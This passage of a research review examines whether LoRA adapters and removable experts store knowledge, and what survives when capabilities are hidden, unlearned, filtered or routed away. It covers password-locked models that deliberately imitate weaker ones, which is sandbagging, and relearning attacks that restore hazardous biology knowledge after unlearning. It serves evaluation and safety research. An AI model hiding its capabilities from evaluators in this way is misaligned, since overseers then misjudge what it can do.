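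Merging the three most likely adapters with TIES made up for some of the routing errors and brought the score to about that of the single adapter. Plain concatenation failed because it added three updates at full strength, and scaling them down recovered most of the loss. Pulici and colleagues had the opposite problem with scale.

Merging adapters can lower accuracy even when all of them are relevant. Back and colleagues merged the adapters for one to five papers, always including the papers that the questions came from. Accuracy fell with each adapter they added.

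These problems combine on longer stories. On NarrativeQA, which asks about whole books and film scripts, Back and colleagues trained one adapter for each section of a text. Llama-3.1-8B scored 13.1 without an adapter, 27.1 with one adapter for the whole text, and 22.4 with the three most relevant section adapters merged. With the text in the prompt, it scored 33.8, and adding the three merged adapters raised this to 38.8. The adapters clearly help even when the model can read the text, but the gain could come from either stored content or practice at answering questions.

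### Adapters for single documents

Adapters trained on single documents make it possible to separate storing content from learning how to do the task. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that trains one LoRA module for each document in a collection, using the text together with questions and answers about it. When a user asks a question, the system finds relevant documents and adds their modules to the backbone instead of putting the text in the prompt. Giving the modules general training on the task before they learned a document improved the results significantly, so part of what a module learns seems to be how to answer questions, regardless of the document.

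The clearest evidence that such modules can hold facts comes from *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a separate adapter on Qwen3.5-2B for each of 150 films. Each adapter was trained on a short list of facts and eight questions about its film, then tested on four other questions. On questions with one main answer, such as who directed the film, Qwen3.5-2B scored 0.7% alone and 25.0% with the film's adapter.

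The researchers then tried different adapters on 30 of the films. With a film's own adapter, the model answered 30.0% of the questions. With an adapter for another film it answered 1.7%, the same as the backbone alone, and with a random-weight adapter it answered none. If the adapters had only taught the model a way of answering, or that the subject was films, another film's adapter should have helped too, but even the one for the most similar film in the collection did not.

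The adapters still missed most of the answers, although they had far more space than they needed. The facts about a typical film take up 188 bytes of text, while each adapter file is about 11 megabytes. The difficulty seems to be recalling a fact when the question differs from those in training.

*Mostly Reading* shows that an adapter can raise test scores by teaching the model how to answer rather than by storing facts. Pulici and colleagues trained adapters for 150 Wikipedia articles on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. With the article in the prompt, the model scored 0.504 without an adapter and 0.822 with the article's own adapter. But randomly chosen adapters for other articles produced 82% of that gain. An adapter trained on an article's questions and answers, but not its text, scored 0.773. Most of the gain came from learning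 to pick short answers out of a text, which all the adapters had done.

The results were very different when the prompt did not include the article. In this test, each question became a sentence with a blank, a form that no adapter had seen in training. An article's own adapter improved recall by 0.094 over the backbone. On larger collections of articles, random adapters recovered only 2% of the gain from an article's own adapter, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The adapters trained only on questions and answers recalled less than the backbone did.

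These adapters held content from their articles, but the test can't show how much of it was new. The articles were probably in Llama's pretraining data, since the backbone alone reached 81% of the adapters' recall in the larger collections. Part of the improvement may be better access to facts the backbone already had.

Merging adapters kept most of what they had learned about how to answer, but lost most of the facts. When Pulici and colleagues merged the adapters for 16 or more articles, the result kept 87% to 89% of the gain with the article in the prompt, but only 12% to 16% of the gain without it. Limited capacity was not the cause, because a single adapter of the same size trained on all the articles kept 94% of the gain without the article.

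A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each adapter's effect on the answers is the sum of a part S that all the adapters share and a part Dᵢ that only adapter i has. The average of n adapters is then

S + (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ) ÷ n

Averaging n adapters keeps the part they share at full strength but shrinks the part specific to each document to 1/n. Real networks do not combine effects this neatly, but the pattern fits the results. The averaged adapter still elicits what all the adapters have in common, though it recalls poorly what only one of them holds. A merged library can therefore improve scores on many tasks even after most of the specialised knowledge in its adapters has become unusable.

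News published after a model's pretraining gives a cleaner test of new facts. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses 600 questions about articles from 2025. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 15.8% correctly without help, 20.3% with adapters for the right passages and 69.8% with the passages in its prompt. The adapters held only a few new facts. Each had rank 2 and was trained for only one pass over a few examples, so longer training might have stored more. Earlier evaluations made such adapters look better because they used a score that penalises long answers, and the adapters made the model's answers shorter.

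With the passages also in the prompt, the adapters raised the score to 77.2%. The control adapter, trained for general question answering on 400 examples from many documents, helps show how much of such a gain comes from practice at answering questions. On multi-step questions with the relevant passages in the prompt, document adapters did better than this control in five of six comparisons. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 80.7% with document adapters and 73.0% with the general adapter. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which rose from 28.3% to 47.3% with the general adapter but only to 40.0% with document adapters. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to knowledge from the documents, but practice clearly explains part of them.

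### Adapters generated from a text

Training a separate adapter for every document is slow, so some systems use a second network (a hypernetwork) to generate the modules, as in the study by Zheng and colleagues. According to the pseudocode in *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), the frozen backbone processes the text, and the hypernetwork turns the resulting activations into a module. For long texts, it combines the modules from several sections.

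*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains how such a system can learn to do this. A teacher, which is the frozen backbone with the document in its prompt, answers a question. The student is the same backbone without the document but with the generated module. Training changes the hypernetwork so that the student's answers become more like the teacher's:

probability of an answer given (question; backbone + module) ≈ probability of the answer given (document, question; backbone)

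The hypernetwork can reduce the difference by writing the document's facts into the module. It can also do so by producing nearly the same module every time, which makes the model answer in the right style.

An earlier system, DyP-RAG, seems to have produced nearly the same module for every passage. On the 2025 news questions, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 9.2% with DyP-RAG's modules and 8.5% without them. Modules for unrelated passages were almost as similar to each other as those for passages from the same article. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* infers that DyP-RAG produced general patterns for the task regardless of the document's content.

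Newer results are more promising. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) generated modules for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. The modules were tested on documents of up to 4,096 tokens that the hypernetwork had not been trained on, with only a three-word instruction in the prompt. The model's top choice for the next token was correct 84.9% of the time with the module and 63.4% without it. The model receives the correct earlier tokens before each prediction, so after a few sentences the text indicates the topic even without a module. A topic cue from the module is therefore unlikely to explain a gain of 21.5 percentage points. Testing a module generated from another document on the same subject would show how much of the gain depends on the particular text.

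Generated modules have more in common with each other than trained ones do. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, found that modules from two hypernetworks were strongly aligned across documents, while modules trained directly on different documents were nearly perpendicular to each other. The common part could be a general way of answering, as with DyP-RAG, or the modules could have a similar form just because the same network generates them all. Yang and colleagues also found that combining the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents and then generating a single module from the result consistently worked better than merging the finished modules.

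## What is left when a capability is hidden, unlearned, withheld or detached

A skill that disappears when an adapter is removed may still be in the backbone but out of reach. To learn how to tell a missing skill from an inaccessible one, researchers experiment on models whose contents they know in advance. They hide a skill the model certainly has, try to erase facts it learned in pretraining, keep a subject out of its training data, or confine the subject to a part of the model they can remove. Then they measure how much training it takes to restore the capability.

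### Skills hidden behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker one. For example, a model with 7 billion weights that could write good code learned to give the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. The password still brings out the skill, so the skill must be in the weights, and any test that fails to find it underestimates what the model can do.

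Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish possessing a capability from exhibiting it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do the task well, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but couldn't include a French-English dictionary.

A little fine-tuning without the password usually unlocked the models. In programming and mathematics, where answers are long, one good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter carries less information than a full solution. Examples written by a weaker model restored only part of the performance.

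Unlocking also spread to problems the examples did not cover. Training on one area of mathematics restored the others, and a model locked on both programming and mathematics could regain one skill through training on examples of the other. Using a separate password for each area did not prevent this. Programming examples can hardly teach mathematics, so the mathematical skill that returned must already have been in the model.

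Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of training on examples, recovered most of the performance in programming. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that was so bad at mathematics that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward. GRPO failed to store planted secrets for the same reason, but here the model had the skill all along. So when RL fails to bring out a capability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

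Fine-tuning created these locks, and a lock added late in training may be unusually easy to undo. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small Transformers from random weights on a simple task with numbers, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking them took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, but still only a small number.

Other ways of hiding a skill resist prompting better. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used a method based on circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on chosen inputs. Prompting still revealed hidden knowledge in multiple-choice tests, while steering the activations did not. In a programming task, only fine-tuning revealed the skill. An operator who detaches an adapter and tests the backbone only with prompts could therefore wrongly conclude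 that the backbone lacks the skill.

Making a hidden capability harder to recover can also damage it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds training stages that make hidden knowledge harder to reach by prompting or fine-tuning, but warns that a low score may then reflect a lost capability instead of a hidden one. By contrast, Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately trained the strong behaviour into the original password-locked models, so it may have been easier to bring out than a skill that a model happens to have but never shows.

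### Facts that survive unlearning

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to erase selected knowledge from a finished model. A low score on the target facts doesn't show that it has worked, since a password lock also produces low scores. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter definition. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not depend on which year is correct. In the notation of information theory,

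I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the weights before unlearning, U for the unlearning method and Y for the correct answer. I is the amount of information the final weights give about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test. After unlearning, they retrain the model on four fifths of the facts it was supposed to forget and test it on the remaining fifth. The facts must be independent, like the years of unrelated events, so that retraining can restore the model's tendency to answer such questions but can't supply the answers it is tested on. If the model gives the right year for an event that was not in the retraining data, the year must still have been in its weights.

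An experiment with invented people supports this reasoning. Deeb and Roger gave them random birth years, none of which the model had learned before. They trained the model on some of the people and tested it on the others. Its accuracy in the test was at most 31.2%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four answers.

Retraining restored the missing answers when the facts came from pretraining. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One raises the model's loss on the target facts while keeping it low on other text, and another trains the model on wrong answers. The third, RMU, disturbs the model's activations when it processes text about the target subject. After retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high on the held-out facts as the original model did after the same retraining. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other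 questions to 25%, retraining could still recover most of the dates of historical events.

The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80% on a test with four answer choices, random guessing would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31%.

Facts learned in fine-tuning were easier to erase. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the invented birth years, then made it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to guessing if the model had learned nearly all the years. The third, RMU, again left much more to recover. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that testing unlearning on newly added facts can make the methods look better than they are.

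The test can miss knowledge if a model hides each fact separately, because retraining on some facts may then not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model by storing invented birth years in the first half of its layers, then training the second half to hide some people's years but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised it to 83% on the rest, so the test still detected the hidden knowledge. The test doesn't work for broad skills such as programming, because practice on some problems improves a model's ability to solve others.

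Resistance to retraining can also indicate general damage. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend either to leave knowledge recoverable or to destroy too much. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found both outcomes in unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, modest retraining raised accuracy by 27 percentage points after unlearning with RMU and by 30 after unlearning with a variant of it. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour.

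Newer methods do somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test to models with nearly the same accuracy after unlearning. Similar starting accuracy matters because a model that starts lower has more room to improve. In these comparisons, adding the paper's method left less knowledge to recover on both datasets.

Unlearning can also lower a mixture-of-experts model's score without erasing any knowledge. *GRIP* (2026) explains that training can change the router so that questions no longer reach the experts that hold the answers.

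### Language models that never saw the subject

The surest way to know that a model lacks some knowledge is to keep that knowledge out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents.

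O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts related to such risks. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than guessing on it. The filtered models' general abilities showed no sign of damage.

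O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models remained substantially resistant. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat 305 million tokens as an upper limit on what it takes to recover the lost performance. That is about 1/1,800 of the original training data, and they estimate the cost at less than 100 dollars. Withholding data makes a capability much harder to restore than hiding it does, but at this size the barrier is still low.

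The clearest contrast came from fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking in models that had seen the hazardous documents but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The articles could hardly have taught the missing subject, so the knowledge that returned must have been in the weights. Circuit breaking in this study used trained LoRA modules, so here an adapter hid knowledge that the backbone held, whereas developers want a removable module to hold knowledge that the backbone lacks.

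Filtering removed the models' knowledge of the subject, but they still did well on questions about it when the prompt included a passage with the answer. As with the adapters trained on single documents, finding an answer in a text and recalling it from the weights are separate abilities.

Some apparent relearning may be better guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models on deliberately false text about the subject, and the models' scores often rose. False statements can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models became more familiar with biology in general and better at exploiting weaknesses in the test. Training on true text may raise scores partly for the same reasons.

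Filtering individual tokens from training data can weaken a capability far more than filtering whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares removing whole documents on medicine with removing only the medical tokens inside documents. In the largest models, document filtering reduced medical performance to that of an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computation, while token filtering reduced it to that of one trained with less than 1/7,000. The gap is plausible because documents on other subjects often contain medical passages, which a document filter keeps.

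### Protein models trained without viruses

Some developers of biological models already withhold data from training. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning it on excluded genomes, but they had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare against, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability this restored.

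Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained matched ESM-2-type models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effects, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, filtering out viral proteins lowered the correlation by an average of 0.124 across 31 viral datasets, with most of the loss in one family, the retroviruses. Results on non-viral proteins hardly changed. The loss grew with model size because larger models learn more from viral data. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

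Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This took at most about 1.4 billion tokens for any model size, and under 80 dollars of computing time for the largest model. The widest filter removed 4.8% of the proteins. If those are of average length, an unfiltered model would process roughly 15 billion tokens of them in pretraining, more than ten times what the filtered models used to recover.

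Models never trained on viral proteins had no stored knowledge of them to recover. They probably learned them quickly because much of what they had learned about other proteins also applied to viral ones. Fast relearning is therefore evidence of stored knowledge only if a model never trained on the domain learns it more slowly.

How complete a recovery seems also depends on the comparison. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, which implies that the gap was about 0.116. But fine-tuning on the same measurements also improved the unfiltered model, and the filtered one was still 0.091 behind, so most of the disadvantage from never having seen viral proteins remained.

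A model's features can even distinguish a class of proteins that the model has learned little about. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear predictor can separate viral from cellular proteins using ESM3-open's features. The model learned mainly from cellular proteins, and viral ones look unusual by comparison. Detecting a domain from a backbone's features is therefore weak evidence that the backbone has learned the domain.

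### Modules built to hold a domain

Filtering produces only a model without the capability. If some users need it, the developer has to train a second model or put the domain in a removable part. An early design, *DEMix Layers* (2021), gives each domain its own expert in the network. Each text's domain label determines which expert it trains, and an operator can later mix, add or remove experts. But the experts share the rest of the network, which learns from every domain, so removing an expert leaves whatever the shared parts learned from that domain.

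*FlexOlmo* (2025) keeps the data further apart. Each data owner trains an expert separately on private text, and a router combines the experts without joint training. Operators can include or exclude an expert, and with it the influence of its data, without retraining the model. Combining the general expert with the owners' experts improved results by an average of 41% across 31 tasks. The experts are separated by dataset rather than by subject, so the general expert, which learned from public text, may still contain a good deal of knowledge about an excluded expert's subject.

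Traces of a removed expert can also remain in weights it shared with other experts. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) combines finished specialist models by keeping their MLPs as separate experts and averaging their other weights. If an operator removes one expert's MLPs, the average still includes its contribution. The paper recommends keeping the full average only when perfect unlearning isn't necessary. Otherwise, the operator can recalculate the average without the removed model.

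### Gradient routing and selective masking

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, train a network so that examples from one domain update only a chosen region of it. They multiply each weight's gradient, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the loss, by a mask that depends on the data. Setting the region to zero after training removes the capability it holds.

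Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. Biology articles could update only the reserved weights. They ran a tenth of the other articles through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained all the weights as usual.

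After the reserved weights were removed, the model predicted biology text less well than two models trained on filtered data. One had trained without biology articles, and the other without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. Masking can remove more than filtering because articles on other subjects also contain passages about biology. Once the reserved weights have specialised, they respond to these passages and store most of what the model learns from them. The method slowed learning on general subjects by 5% to 6%.

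Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, from which they aimed to remove the Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

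The unlearned model relearned biology from much less text than the masked and filtered models did. To predict biology as well as an ordinary model, the masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text, the two filtered models needed 85 and 92 million, and the model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million. The full training data was 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, of which 3.7%, or about 137 million tokens, was biology. The masked and filtered models needed about two thirds of that amount to relearn biology, and the unlearned model needed about a tenth.

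The filtered protein models also caught up with less than a tenth of the original exposure, but that result means something different. The Wikipedia experiment includes models that never trained on biology articles, which provide a baseline for how long learning takes from scratch. By that standard, RMU had left most of the knowledge in the weights.

### Removable modules compared with LoRA

Roland and colleagues developed a related method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), and compared it with LoRA. GRAM adds a small module for each restricted domain beside every MLP. Text from a domain always updates that domain's module and sometimes updates the main network too. Updating the main network helps the model learn the domain, but it also means that some domain knowledge remains when the module is removed.

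The researchers express performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.78 means that the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model did 78% of the way through its training. The table shows results for small models trained on children's stories, with four topics that could be removed. For LoRA, the researchers first trained a backbone without the four topics, then added one module per topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes the model's predictions on a subject as uncertain as possible.

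| Method | Other topics | Topic kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Even with filtering, the removed topics have a ratio of 0.78, because stories about other topics teach most of the same language. LoRA's ratio is lower, but its backbone was also worse on the other topics, so the lower ratio doesn't mean it removed more. Dividing the ratio for removed topics by the ratio for other topics gives between 0.81 and 0.82 for filtering, GRAM and LoRA. A little retraining almost completely undid the unlearning. DEMix did badly on everything, probably because each expert had to learn basic language from its own topic's stories.

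The pattern held in more realistic models with 800 million weights. The removable domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. GRAM and LoRA both performed close to filtering on the domains they kept and on those they removed. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, performance on withheld domains fell further behind that of an ordinary model as size increased, and both methods stayed close to filtering.

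Roland and colleagues point out that having so little text per domain favours LoRA. LoRA also did worse than GRAM when several modules were active at once. But in this setting, a detachable LoRA module worked about as well as training a separate model without the domain.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Gradient routing has to begin before a model learns the domain, but Jin and colleagues' method, REX, works on a mixture-of-experts model that is already trained. It copies the experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. The copies are the removable experts. Training on hazardous text then updates only the copies. Training on general text updates the original experts with the copies switched off, so the hazardous knowledge in the originals gets no further training and fades. Two extra loss terms steer hazardous text towards the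 copies and general text away from them.

Removing the copies from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered its WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than 3. Some hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in parts that REX does not train at this stage, such as attention, so Jin and colleagues finish with a light round of RMU. The resulting model scored 32.4% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 83.2% for the original.

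After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the REX model scored 42.8%, while the best unlearned model had risen from 44.1% to 78.3%. In the process that Jin and colleagues describe, however, the developer reattaches the removable experts for this fine-tuning and removes them again before release, so they can absorb some of the knowledge that returns. The result shows that a developer can continue training without losing the separation. It is weaker evidence of how much the released model, which no longer has those experts, would relearn if someone fine-tuned it.

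### When the backbone has already seen the domain

LoRA matched filtering in Roland and colleagues' experiments because the backbone had trained without the removable domains. When they labelled only half of the training data, the backbone also trained on unlabelled text about virology or cybersecurity. After removal, the restricted domains had a compute ratio of 0.85 with LoRA, the same as with filtering, but 0.60 with GRAM. GRAM's modules were present during pretraining and could absorb much of the unlabelled text, whereas the LoRA modules were added after the backbone had already learned from it.

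Most developers who use LoRA start with a general model pretrained on text from every domain, labelled or not. On Roland and colleagues' scale, such a backbone is the ordinary model, with a ratio of 1, and detaching a LoRA module returns it to that level. Detaching is more thorough than the unlearning methods Deeb and Roger tested, but only for facts the backbone never saw, such as the invented telephone list.

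Deeb and Roger's test could help show whether a particular adapter holds domain knowledge or only elicits what the backbone already has. A researcher would detach the adapter, train the backbone on some of the domain's facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. Many correct answers would mean that the backbone already held much of the domain knowledge, as Jeong and colleagues' results suggest for medicine.

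For skills, the researcher would also need a matching backbone that never saw the domain, to compare how fast the two learn it. Such pairs are rare because each requires a second pretraining run. The largest matched language models in these studies have 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the models companies now build their adapters on.
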